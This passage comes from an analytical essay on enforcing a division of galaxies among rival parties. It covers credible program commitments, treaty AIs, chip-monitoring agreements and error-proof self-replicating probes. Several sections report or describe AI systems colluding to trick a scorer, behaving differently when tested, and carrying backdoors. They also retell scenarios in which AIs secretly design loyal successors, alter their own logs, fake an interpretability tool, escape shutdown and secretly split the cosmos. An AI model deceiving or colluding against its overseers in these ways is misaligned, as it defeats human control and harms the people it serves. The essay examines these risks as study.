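Tennenholtz made the same assumption, since his players submit their programs to a computer that runs exactly what they submitted. A party with a launcher could show its rival one program and run another, or replace the program after the rival had read it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists later changes to the code and code that nobody can fully inspect among the main difficulties for such commitments.

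Being able to trust the hardware matters as much as being able to read the program it runs. In *Regulating AGI*, an essay on using mathematical proof to constrain AI, Omohundro warns that somebody with physical access to a chip can probe and alter it using tools such as electron microscopes, and that a device in an adversary's hands is far harder to secure than one behind guards and fences. A rival's launch computer would be in the rival's hands, so it would be hard to secure. The parties could run both programs on one jointly guarded machine, but they would still have to rule out hidden code and tampering in it.

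A trained neural network presents a harder problem because it consists of billions of numbers set by training, which no one can yet read as instructions. The parties could still test each other's networks and observe the outputs, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that observation is not enough if a player can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees. The stable outcomes are then the same as if nobody had seen anything, which in the launch example means a race. Testing has this weakness if a system can tell tests from real use, because it could then behave perfectly on every test and differently elsewhere.

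Seeing part of a program can still help. Duclaux and colleagues calculated the results of every match between eight simple programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. When programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended up cooperating. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. When each program had only a rough idea of which opponent it faced, more information led to more cooperation, except in narrow ranges where the programs knew very little. These were short programs with known behaviour, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for how much of a real network a rival would have to understand.

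The parties could avoid reading networks by having a network write an ordinary program to control the launchers. Omohundro similarly proposes surrounding an AI with software that checks every action against precise rules before it goes ahead, with a mathematical proof that the software does so. A party could check its rival's proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Duclaux and colleagues took this approach, with AI agents writing most of their 159,000 lines of formal proof in about two months and a small program checking each theorem. Glass calls it hopeless in practice to verify a general program written by an adversary. Both views can be right, since parties that wanted an agreement could write their programs to be easy to verify and refuse to deal with anyone who did not.

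Even a proven program binds only the equipment it controls. A party could run the proven program on its declared launchers and send a single probe from somewhere else, where its rival would have no program to read. If one AI system ran all of a party's industry, the party could perhaps prove that none of it would build an undeclared launcher. It would still have to prove that it had no other industry, which would take inspectors and telescopes.

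The AI systems might also cooperate against the people they act for. Duclaux and colleagues study transparency mainly because of this risk, since many safety methods rely on one AI to check another and fail if the two collude. They cite reports on the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick the system scoring them, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Parties that let their AI systems read each other closely enough to trust each other would have to accept that risk or restrict the systems to the question of launching probes.

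### Threats and races to commit

A program that can make a promise credible can also make a threat credible. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a player can benefit from making an irreversible commitment that serves as a threat.

Suppose one party irrevocably installs a program that launches unless the other accepts 41% of the resources. The other party gets 40% if it launches too and 41% if it gives in, so it gives in. The more a race would destroy, the more the first party to commit can demand. If a race left each party with only 20%, the first to commit could demand almost 80%. This weakens one of the few reassuring ideas in the theory of war, that the destructiveness of fighting gives both sides a reason to avoid it.

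Each party would then want to commit before the other. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. The danger is that the parties bind themselves while they still know little about each other and end up with demands that cannot both be met. For example, if both install the program above, both will launch.

Exchanging programs simultaneously, as Tennenholtz's players do, would remove the advantage of going first only if neither party has already bound itself. A party could also submit a program that launches against any program demanding more than its agreed share. A rival that reads this program before committing itself gains nothing by a threat, since it would end up with 0.4 instead of 0.5. An allocation agreed in advance helps because both parties then know which demands to refuse. But a party must commit to refusing before its rival makes the threat.

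Another reply is to accept that demands will sometimes clash and try to make the clash less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that each contain a default program, which plays as its owner would have played anyway, and a renegotiation rule, which replaces a bad outcome with one that is better for everybody. The programs first work out what would happen if all of them followed their defaults. If their rules all select the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

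In the launch example, two parties might each have a default program that demands 55% and launches if refused. These programs would lead to a race, and each party would get 0.4. If both added a rule that turned a race into an even split, each would get 0.5. A party that added the rule while its rival did not would be no worse off.

However, the two rules have to match. If one party's rule turns a race into an even split and the other's turns it into 55 to 45, the programs go back to their defaults and both launch, so the parties may end up disagreeing about the rule instead of the share. Renegotiation also doesn't help against a threat that succeeds, because when one party gives in and takes 41%, nothing has been wasted and no other division would be better for both.

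## A treaty AI that rival parties could both trust

Two programs that read each other can still start a race if their rules don't match, or if one party runs something other than what it showed. The parties could instead build one program together and let it decide. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) suggests this as a possible solution to commitment problems, though it calls the idea speculative. Rivals with different values might agree on a compromise, design AI systems that pursue it, and give those systems enough power, including military power, to uphold it later. A party that had since grown stronger could not go back on its promise, because it would no longer control the decision. How much the parties must trust the system depends on which jobs it does.

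### Verifying, judging and enforcing

A verifier establishes facts, such as whether a craft has left and where it is heading. It needs sensors, access to places the parties would rather hide, and enough engineering knowledge to notice when a power station is really part of a launcher, but it needs no power over anyone. An AI verifier could also be more discreet than human inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a common objection to monitoring, that countries would refuse any measure that might leak trade secrets. A jointly built system could look at everything, report only whether a party had complied, and erase the rest.

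Judging means applying the treaty's terms to the facts. For example, someone has to decide whether a probe that stops at a neighbour's star to refuel has settled there, and who owns the stars when two galaxies with different owners merge. A judge can do this without weapons, but both sides must accept its interpretation of the terms, and that interpretation must stay the same over time.

Enforcing means stopping a breach or reversing it. Near the Sun, controlling the launchers might be enough. In a distant galaxy, an enforcer would need industry and weapons of its own, which would also make it a political power.

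A hypothetical example shows why the parties might not want one system to do all three jobs. Suppose one launch in 1,000 breaks the agreement, and the system catches 99% of breaches but wrongly flags 1% of honest launches. Out of 100,000 launches, it would flag 99 breaches and 999 honest launches. Human judges could recheck the flagged launches, but a system that acted on its own findings would destroy about ten honest probes for every cheating one.

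### How the parties might build one

Nobody has built a treaty AI, but published scenarios and proposals suggest that the parties would start by turning the treaty into a specification. This document would describe how the AI should behave in enough detail for its makers to train and test it. The specification would need launch dates, a definition of settlement, a map of who owns which galaxies, and a rule for when clauses conflict. Astronomers have not yet mapped all 20 billion galaxies within reach, so it would also need a rule for those not yet seen.

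Next, the parties would train the system together. Each would worry that the other had planted a backdoor, a hidden feature that serves one side when triggered, so each would want to examine all the code and training data. Ideally, each would also repeat the training on its own machines and check that it got the same system.

Both sides would then audit the result. Each would need its own testing tools, since a flaw in a shared tool would mislead them both.

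The system would then need hardware that neither side could secretly alter, so any tampering would have to leave a trace that inspectors could find. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, imagines chips that can run only the treaty AI. Making enough of them takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new model on them. Auditors then use tamper-resistant devices on the servers to confirm that nobody is training models, and the data centres gradually come back online while factories make the rest of the new chips.

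A treaty AI has only the information its sensors report. If each party supplied its own cameras, a cheating party could send old pictures of an empty launch site. The parties would have to guard the sensors jointly and compare readings from several independent ones.

The last step is to deal with the parties' own AI systems, which could otherwise overpower or evade the new one. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, proposes replacing them gradually while each side watches the other. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. If the two sides started out equal, the defector would be outmatched 1.3 to 0.7.

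The argument is weaker when the sides are unequal. Suppose that one side is k times as strong as the other and has handed a share r of its infrastructure to the treaty AI. If it defects, it has k(1 − r) against 1 + kr, so it loses the upper hand only when

r > (k − 1)/2k

A side twice as strong as its rival could back out and win until it had handed the treaty AI more than 25% of its infrastructure. For a side ten times as strong, the threshold is 45%. The stronger side could reassure the weaker one by going first, because the threshold doesn't depend on how much the weaker side has handed over. This assumes that the treaty AI turns on the defector as planned and that strength is proportional to infrastructure.

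A defector from an agreement on cosmic resources only has to get one probe away, without winning a war. *AI 2027* acknowledges that either side could hide data centres, but argues that the treaty-bound AIs in its scenario would then hunt for them. These AIs could also search for hidden launchers, though least effectively at the start, when they ran little of the economy.

A milder arrangement would leave each party's systems running but require the treaty AI's approval before they could use a launcher. Each party would then have to prove that it had no launcher outside the treaty AI's control. The same difficulty arises when programs read each other's code.

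### Consensus-1

*AI 2027* includes a treaty AI called Consensus-1. The story has two endings, which split after OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. Consensus-1 appears in the "race" ending, where a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of people.

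In the scenario, the United States and China both have enormous AI-run arsenals by 2029. Their AI systems propose replacing themselves with a single successor that would pursue the success of both countries. The two systems design this successor, Consensus-1, and its hardware together. America replaces its chips under international monitoring, and so does China, according to the scenario's notes. But neither AI system shares its country's goals, so the compromise is between the two systems rather than the two countries, and Consensus-1 inherits the systems' goals. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, even though both governments have kept their side of the treaty.

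The notes also describe how a system could pass an audit in such a world. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. People can read all of its code but can't understand it.

The scenario's race ending was written first and describes what its writers found most plausible, so it isn't a recommendation. According to a separate passage, a jointly designed AI could work if its makers had already solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals they intend. In the "slowdown" ending, the American AI does what its overseers want, and the United States gives China's misaligned AI some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

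In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, another Consensus-1 enforces a division of space. Agent-4 escapes from OpenBrain and allies with Deep-2, a Chinese system that is also misaligned. They negotiate with Elara-3, an American system that shares its makers' goals. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 keeps 25% for the United States and its allies. The three then design Consensus-1 to enforce a public arms-control treaty and, secretly, this division.

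It works, and humanity permanently loses three quarters of the cosmos. Only the highest levels of the American government knew about the split, and China's leaders realise too late that their own AI has betrayed them. Even the AI systems that designed Consensus-1 are not entirely sure they gave it the right goals.

In both stories, Consensus-1 serves the parties that understood its design. The stories show how every step of the construction could go as planned and still produce an AI that enforces someone else's bargain, but they are not evidence about how real systems would behave.

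### An AI that remembers what the parties meant

A written agreement meant to last billions of years would leave many gaps. Finnveden and colleagues point out that writing records only a little of what its authors thought. For example, nobody can work out what the Bible's authors would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology. An AI could store far more. Before the agreement took effect, it could spend a long time questioning the parties about borderline cases and the purpose of each rule. When a dispute arose, the parties, or other AI systems, could start a fresh copy from the stored version and ask it to rule.

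The fresh copy would still have to learn how the world had changed, and learning might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three warning signs: the ruling plainly contradicts the original terms; the original version, given a faithful summary of the new reasoning, would object that the reasoning broke a rule the original never wanted broken; or the verdict depends on the order in which the judge heard the arguments. To catch this, several copies could hear the same case in different orders, and copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. If the copies still disagreed, they could choose an outcome that might not be the best but could not be catastrophic, such as leaving a disputed galaxy empty.

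Finnveden and colleagues then separate interpreting the terms from getting other systems to follow them. A complex agreement could have a central interpreter, and other systems would need only to predict its rulings reasonably well, be motivated to follow them, and consult it when unsure. Testers could check this more easily than whether every system had absorbed the whole agreement, because they could compare each prediction with an actual ruling.

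Distance limits this scheme. A system in Andromeda would wait 5 million years for an answer, so every distant region would need its own interpreter. Error correction could keep the stored copies identical, but interpreters that had been exposed to different events might still rule differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the parties could agree beforehand on a procedure for settling these differences when separated groups meet again, but this would come too late if one group had already used up a galaxy.

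The parties might also disagree about whose intentions the AI should learn. Negotiators sometimes leave a clause vague because they can't agree on it, and an AI that had to interpret the clause would settle the question for them. A party might therefore prefer crude rules whose results it could predict.

Both sides would also have to test whether the AI was loyal to the agreement. Finnveden and colleagues propose simulating situations it might face, especially crises, and reading its internal computations for signs that it was trying to work out whether it was in a test. Testers at least as capable as the AI should be able to spot clues that a situation is a test. But they can't simulate every situation. Some are easy to recognise and nearly impossible to fake, such as being shown the factors of a very large number that nobody has been able to factorise. An AI could behave well until it saw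 those factors. Other situations, such as a dispute after a million years of settlement, would take too long to simulate. For these, Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision and better tools for reading the AI's internal computations.

They are confident that an institution could preserve its goals as information, but less sure that AI systems would keep following those goals. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within, though they have no argument that rules out every source of it.

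### Whether present systems stay within their limits

Current AI systems fall far short of this standard. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can adjust a trained model's parameters by hand to give it a particular goal. Despite their developers' efforts, models still cheat on tasks and lie to users, and users can talk them into breaking their rules.

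Tests also become less informative as models learn to recognise them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. Models behaved better when they believed they were being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising the tests.

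Tests can show that a treaty AI is unsafe, but passing them doesn't prove that it is safe. A common statistical rule of thumb is that if a system passes n independent tests without failing, its failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. To expect fewer than one wrong ruling across 20 billion galaxies, the parties would need about 60 billion tests without a failure. Even that many would be weak evidence if the AI could tell the tests from real disputes.

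*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, still lists defining a system's purpose and assessing whether it works as specified among its research priorities. The parties would need the first to write a treaty AI's specification and the second to audit the result.

### The need to solve alignment first

A treaty AI that ignored its terms would be worse than no treaty, because both sides would have given it control of their defences. *AI 2027* accepts that designing such an AI jointly is impossible today and would become easy only after someone had solved alignment for superintelligent systems.

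One reply is that the parties would need to solve alignment anyway. They would probably depend on superintelligent AI to build launchers and seed probes, and if those systems were misaligned, people might have no share of the cosmos left to protect. But a treaty AI has to convince both sides, and a party might trust its own AI because of private data and years of experience that it couldn't share with a rival.

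Another reply is that a treaty AI is easier to align. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI systems that preserve an institution's goals need only human-level ability. They also don't have to compete with less carefully built systems, so their makers can use slow and expensive safety methods. Their values don't have to match their makers' exactly either. For example, a system that prevented the use of weapons of mass destruction could misjudge some borderline cases, provided it stopped every flagrant one.

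This reply assumes a dominant institution that can keep rival AI systems out of use, which two rivals negotiating a treaty don't yet have. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that an AI may struggle to supervise a much more capable one because it may not understand what the more capable one is doing. A human-level treaty AI might therefore work only if both parties first agreed to limit their own systems, and something other than the treaty AI would have to verify that agreement.

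The parties could also have the AI only verify facts and let people judge and enforce. An AI with this smaller role could cause fewer disasters. People could judge and enforce near the Sun, but not in galaxies that they couldn't reach or hear from in time.

### AI systems that make a deal of their own

The parties may not be able to rely on rival AI systems to keep each other honest, even though each system has a reason to expose the other's tricks. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the Chinese system works out what Agent-5 is doing but says nothing, because both systems would rather support each other against people than fight.

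If a sham treaty required both AI systems to be misaligned, using two would reduce the risk, provided their failures were independent. If each had a one in five chance of being misaligned, both would be misaligned only 4% of the time. But rival developers may use similar training methods, and in the 2026 scenario China steals American models. If the two systems always failed together, the chance of both being misaligned would be 20%.

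Keeping the auditing systems apart might help. In the 2026 scenario, the American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other, and isolates the copies to prevent collusion. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has already altered its own logs and casts doubt on Elara-3, so scientists can't be sure. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but it has already escaped. Elara-3 later tells the White House about the secret offer to divide space. Its honesty lets American leaders make an informed choice, though by then the other two systems have enough weapons to force a deal.

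### Agreements that count chips instead

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement that doesn't require anyone to trust an advanced AI. Their draft treaty aims to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover some existing kinds of model.

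The treaty can rely on counting chips because training needs thousands of specialised ones from a concentrated supply chain. Governments would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would initially have continuous physical access. *Article IX* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt, would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations. People would make the judgments through an executive council, led at first by the United States and China, which could change the limits if they proved wrong.

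The AI Futures Project's own proposal also relies on verification, but it would allow slower development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal is meant to spread the work over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new centre. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could check that it was doing so.

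These agreements rely less on AI but more on inspectors, who might see valuable secrets. They also weaken if someone finds a way to train powerful models with far less computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms too, though that research is much harder to track than chips.

Chip monitoring could give the parties time to solve alignment and build a treaty AI, but it could not enforce an allocation of galaxies by itself. Seed probes would need rock and sunlight at their destination, and no one could restrict those by controlling a supply chain. Inspectors could watch the factories and launchers near the Sun, but they could not follow the probes.

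## Probes hard-coded to settle only assigned regions

Once a probe has left, any limit on where it settles has to be carried on board. The simplest is a rule that lets the probe copy itself only at places on an agreed list and is copied unchanged into every new probe. The rule works without messages from home and doesn't require anyone to trust an advanced AI's judgement.

### How the rule would work

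The probe would carry a list of the stars that its party may settle. A label of 38 bits per star is enough to tell apart the Milky Way's 250 billion stars, but the probe also needs enough data to find and recognise its targets. At 100 bytes per star, a list of half the galaxy would take up 12.5 trillion bytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Astronomers could not write such a list today. Gaia, a European space telescope, has measured nearly two billion stars, less than 1% of the total.

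On arrival, the probe has to work out which star it has reached. It could find its position from pulsars, dead stars whose radio pulses arrive at very regular intervals, and then compare the star's mass, chemical make-up and planets with the list. Position alone would not be enough, because stars move. A probe that flew to Andromeda at 80% of light speed would arrive with a map 5.6 million years out of date, counting both the light's travel time to Earth and the probe's journey. By then, an error of one kilometre per second in a star's measured speed would put the star about 19 light years from its predicted place, several times the usual distance between neighbouring stars.

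The machinery that makes copies would stay locked until the star matched an entry. The lock has to apply to copying because some probes might never need to land, and a rule about which stars they could land on would not cover them. Osmanov (2019), in *On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes*, calculated how fast probes about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre in radius could multiply by sweeping up gas in a dense cloud. At 1% of light speed, each would copy itself about every six years, and 100 of them would become about 6 × 10³³ in 650 years. The calculation considers only mass, not how a probe could be built out of hydrogen.

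If the star doesn't match the one it was assigned, the probe could fly on to its next target, wait, or shut down permanently. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes carry only enough fuel to brake, so they could not fly on without mining more. The parties would have to decide beforehand whether a stranded probe may take fuel from a neighbour's asteroid. Shutting down is safest for the neighbour, but false alarms could lose a party galaxies it was entitled to settle. Suppose 1% of probes shut down by mistake at the right star, independently of one another. A party that sent two probes to each of 10 billion galaxies would lose about a million galaxies. If it sent three to each, it would lose about 10,000.

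If the star matches, the probe builds its copies, writes the rule into each one, and checks it against the original before switching the copy on. It could also give each copy a different part of its list and delete that part from its own memory. No two probes in the family would then head for the same star, and there could never be more probes than listed stars.

Splitting the list also means the probes don't have to communicate. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013), each simulated probe chose its next unvisited star using perfect, instant knowledge of where all the others were going. Nicholson and Forgan call that assumption unrealistic because information can't travel faster than light. Even with this knowledge, the probes took much longer than necessary to reach the last few stars.

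### Why borders should follow stars

If each party were assigned a volume of space, such as one half of the galaxy, stars would move from one party's territory into another's. The Sun circles the centre of the Milky Way about once every 230 million years at more than 200 kilometres per second, and crosses 1,000 light years in less than 1.5 million years. If a fixed straight line through the centre divided the galaxy between two parties, the Sun would change owners about every 115 million years.

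A border that turned with the galaxy would not work for long either. Stars across much of the disc move at roughly the same speed, so those farther from the centre take longer to complete an orbit. If two stars start side by side, one of them 1,000 light years farther out, the outer star will be 2π × 1,000, or about 6,300, light years short of a full circle when the inner one completes its orbit. A straight border between two territories would therefore smear into a spiral that winds tighter with every orbit. Stars also drift towards and away from the centre, so those from different territories would mix.

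If a list assigns the stars, each star belongs to the same party wherever it goes. But as the stars move, the parties' holdings would gradually mix, until almost every star had a neighbour with a different owner. A small navigational error that was harmless in the middle of a large territory would then be a trespass.

### Mergers, new stars and missing targets

The parties could avoid these problems by assigning whole galaxies, at least until two galaxies merged. A merger would mix their stars, so a probe instructed to settle only one of the two galaxies would have to tell which galaxy each star had come from. Some mergers will happen before any probe arrives, because astronomers see a distant galaxy as it was billions of years ago and a probe would need billions more years to get there.

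A better unit might be a whole group of galaxies held together by gravity. Since the expansion of space carries the groups apart, galaxies would merge only with others that had the same owner. This would not help with the Local Group, which everyone would reach first and several parties would probably want to share, so they would need a list of stars there.

A list of assigned stars can't include stars that don't exist yet. The Milky Way forms a few stars a year, so several hundred million would appear during one orbit of the Sun. If the rule let any probe settle an unlisted star, the parties would again race to claim territory. If it put all unlisted stars off limits, they would lose less than 1% of the galaxy's stars per orbit. They could recover some of those stars by agreeing that each new star belongs to whoever owns the nearest older star of a certain size.

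Some target stars will be missing because the catalogue was wrong or the star has exploded. The rule should not let a probe take the nearest free star instead, because a party could then make its recognition test so strict that its probes often failed to recognise their own targets and took other stars. Each party could have a separate list of spare stars, to use in a fixed order.

Two parties' lists might also include the same star under different names. If neither party's probes may copy themselves at a disputed star, and one star in a million is disputed, the parties lose only 250,000 of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars. But the rule only limits where a probe may settle, so it provides no way to remove a trespasser that the probe finds at its own star.

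### The argument over copying errors

A rule limiting where self-copying probes settle is useful only if it survives repeated copying. Astronomers have argued about whether it would since the 1980s, as part of a debate over why we see no aliens. In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a single civilisation could fill the Milky Way with self-copying probes in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Since we see no such probes, he concluded that there are no other civilisations.

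Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would build such probes, because a copying error, or mutation, might remove whatever limited their numbers and turn them into something like a cancer. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025), they expected runaway probes to consume the galaxy within about 150 generations, by which time there would be 10⁴⁷ of them. That cannot be a literal forecast, because all the stars in the Milky Way together weigh around 10⁴⁴ grams, enough for at most a thousandth of a gram per probe. Larger probes would run out of material before reaching that number.

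Wiley (2011) recounts in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that Tipler accepted the danger but had already pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. They could design a probe so that any altered copy would not function. Wiley thought a simple checksum might be enough.

Wiley also compared probes with cells. Exploring the galaxy would take about 10¹¹ replications, one for each star, whereas a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime. If probes were only as reliable as cells, the risk of a runaway probe would be about 100,000 times lower than one person's risk of cancer. Nicholson and Forgan found the comparison misleading, because a probe would have complex software and many parts that each correspond to a cell. They still agreed that fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from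 building probes.

Even if the comparison is fair, it is less reassuring for an allocation of 20 billion galaxies. Cancer causes about 30% of deaths in rich countries. A risk 100,000 times smaller, or three in a million per galaxy, would still mean runaway probes in about 60,000 galaxies. The case for a settlement rule therefore depends on engineers preventing runaway probes far more reliably than biology prevents cancer.

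### Checksums and majority votes

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from a longer text. Changing the text almost always changes the number. Each new probe could compute the checksum of its rule and start building only if the result matched the original checksum. A 128-bit checksum has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a randomly corrupted copy has a chance of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ of matching.

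If every reachable galaxy had as many stars as the Milky Way, there would be about 5 × 10²¹ reachable stars. Even if probes made 10²² copies and every one was corrupted, the expected number to pass the test would be only 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The risk is greater with Osmanov's microscopic probes. If all 6 × 10³³ in one cloud were corrupted, the expected number to pass would be about 0.00002, and a party might use a great many clouds. A 256-bit checksum would make the expected number negligible even across all those clouds.

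These figures hold only if the checking circuit always works, and the circuit is far more likely to fail than the mathematics. Suppose one copy in a million is corrupted, and the circuit gets stuck and passes everything one time in a billion. Among 10²² copies, about 10 million corrupted ones would get through. Requiring three separate circuits to approve each copy would reduce the expected number to about 10⁻¹¹, if the circuits failed independently.

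A checksum detects damage but doesn't repair it. Ellery and Eiben (2019), in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, recommend error-correcting codes, which add symbols that let a machine reconstruct damaged ones. One code already used on spacecraft adds 32 symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can repair up to 16 damaged symbols in each block. Engineers can apply one code on top of another, which reduces the error rate much faster than it increases the overhead.

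During a long flight, radiation would also damage the stored rule. Ellery and Eiben suggest that each machine keep about five copies of its instructions, as the Space Shuttle carried five computers. The probe would compare the copies bit by bit and use the majority value, so three copies would have to be wrong in the same place to cause an error.

Voting works only if the probe also corrects any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose each stored bit has a one in 100 million chance of flipping in a year. If the probe voted only on arrival at Andromeda, the 12.5-trillion-byte list would have about 30 billion wrong bits. If it voted and rewrote the copies once a century, the list would have about 30. If it did so every year, the expected number would be about 0.003. These figures assume that the flips are independent. A single burst of radiation that damaged every copy in the same place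 could defeat the vote.

Engineers could also use Tipler's idea of stillbirth. Ellery and Eiben discuss machines designed so that every mutation leaves them unable to function. To protect a settlement rule, engineers could encrypt the building plans with a key computed from the rule's text. A single wrong bit in the rule would then make the plans unreadable, and the probe could not build anything.

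### Errors in the machinery

Checksums protect a probe's instructions but not the tools that carry them out. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that a line of probes could break down even if its software never changed. Machines cut, weld and measure with limited accuracy, and if each probe's tools are slightly worse than its parent's, the copies get steadily worse until they can no longer reproduce. Biologists call the equivalent failure in a cell's protein-making machinery an error catastrophe.

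Kowald illustrates this with a toy model in which each generation loses 5% of its parent's abilities, so that after n generations a fraction 0.95ⁿ remains. Replication takes 500 years at first, slows down as the probes get worse, and stops after 45 generations, when they fall below 10% of their original abilities. If the stars are 5 light years apart, the probes never get more than 225 light years from home.

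The result depends heavily on the 5% loss per generation, which Kowald chose only for illustration. With a 1% loss, the line would last 229 generations, and with 0.1%, about 2,300. Replicators would also go through many generations within one solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator would need about 83 doublings to match the mass of Mercury. With a 5% loss, it would stop after 45 doublings, with about a billion tons of machinery.

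Cells avoid this fate because their machinery is accurate enough for the error rate to stabilize. Kowald accepts that engineers could build probes that accurate but argues that nobody would want to, because greater accuracy slows replication and builders who live a few thousand years at most would prefer quick results from nearby stars. Parties dividing up galaxies for billions of years would have more reason to accept slower replication in exchange for accuracy.

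Ellery replied in 2025 that error correction would prevent the catastrophe. That doesn't address Kowald's point about hardware, but Ellery also proposed precise measurement and calibration, which would. A probe could check its parts against a standard that never wears out, such as the wavelength of light that a particular atom emits, instead of against its parent's worn tools.

A line of probes that is wearing out becomes dangerous to neighbours if the instruments that recognise stars fail before the copying machinery does, because a probe would then apply a perfect copy of the rule to the wrong star. If the copying machinery fails first, the line is harmless to them.

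### If one line loses the rule

Suppose a line of probes lost its settlement rule and spread without limit. The closest work on what would happen next concerns probes that eat other probes. In 2005, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes might attack ordinary ones for parts and keep their numbers down. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested this with equations ecologists use for predators and prey. He simulated 500 stars in a ring around the centre of the Milky Way, with both kinds of probe travelling between neighbouring stars.

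In Forgan's model, neither prey nor predator probes died out. In his simplest case with limited resources, a star can support 20,000 prey, and the steady state is about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. When few probes travelled between stars, the network took 200 to 400 million years to stabilise. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, found shortcomings in Forgan's assumptions but agreed that predators would not eliminate the other probes.

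Forgan's model keeps the stars in fixed positions and assumes that resources never run out, and its mutant probes consume other probes rather than settling outside their assigned regions. Still, it gives no reason to hope that a line of probes that broke the rules would die out on its own, so the parties need some way to limit how far such a line could spread.

### Limiting the number of copies

Ellery and Eiben proposed a kill switch for self-replicating machines on the Moon. The machines would need salt, which is scarce there, so people could stop them from multiplying by withholding salt from Earth. Ellery (2022) concedes in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* that this would not work for interstellar probes, which find everything they need on the way.

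Human chromosomes have protective caps called telomeres, which lose 50 to 200 base pairs of DNA each time a cell divides. After roughly 50 divisions, the caps are too short and the cell stops dividing. A probe could limit copying in a similar way, with a counter that falls by one each generation and blocks copying at zero.

The biological counter can also fail. Between 85% and 90% of human tumours switch on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the caps, and most of the rest rebuild them by another route. Ellery concludes that counting mechanisms are vulnerable to this kind of runaway. An engineer could leave out any mechanism that resets the counter, but an error in the counter could have the same effect, so the counter would need the same checksums and votes as the rule.

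The counter is most useful as a backup to the list. If each probe makes one copy per generation, ten generations are enough to settle 1,000 stars. If the list failed but the counter still worked, the probes could settle at most 1,024 stars. Setting the counter to 20 as a safety margin would raise that limit to about a million.

A limit on the number of generations works only if each probe makes few copies. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, two or three generations would be enough to take a whole galaxy, so the parties would have to limit the total number of descendants. For example, a probe could start with a budget of 1,000 descendants, subtract the copies it made, and divide the rest among them, so the total could never exceed 1,000.

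A physical part could enforce that budget more firmly than a number in memory. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a small probe that could make about 70% of its own mass but would bring its microchips from home. If every copy needed one of these chips, the supply of chips would limit the number of copies. At a milligram each, chips for 30,000 stars would weigh as much as Armstrong and Sandberg's whole replicator, and chips for every star in the Milky Way would weigh 250 tons. The method therefore suits small regions, and it would work only until someone there learned to make chips.

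### Mistakes that every copy shares

Accurate copying also preserves any mistake in the original. If the recognition test could not tell two similar stars apart, every probe would have the same flaw, and checksums and votes would not detect it. This is a common-mode failure, in which a shared flaw makes many copies fail together. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost after its main and backup guidance computers, which ran the same software, failed for the same reason within a fraction of a second.

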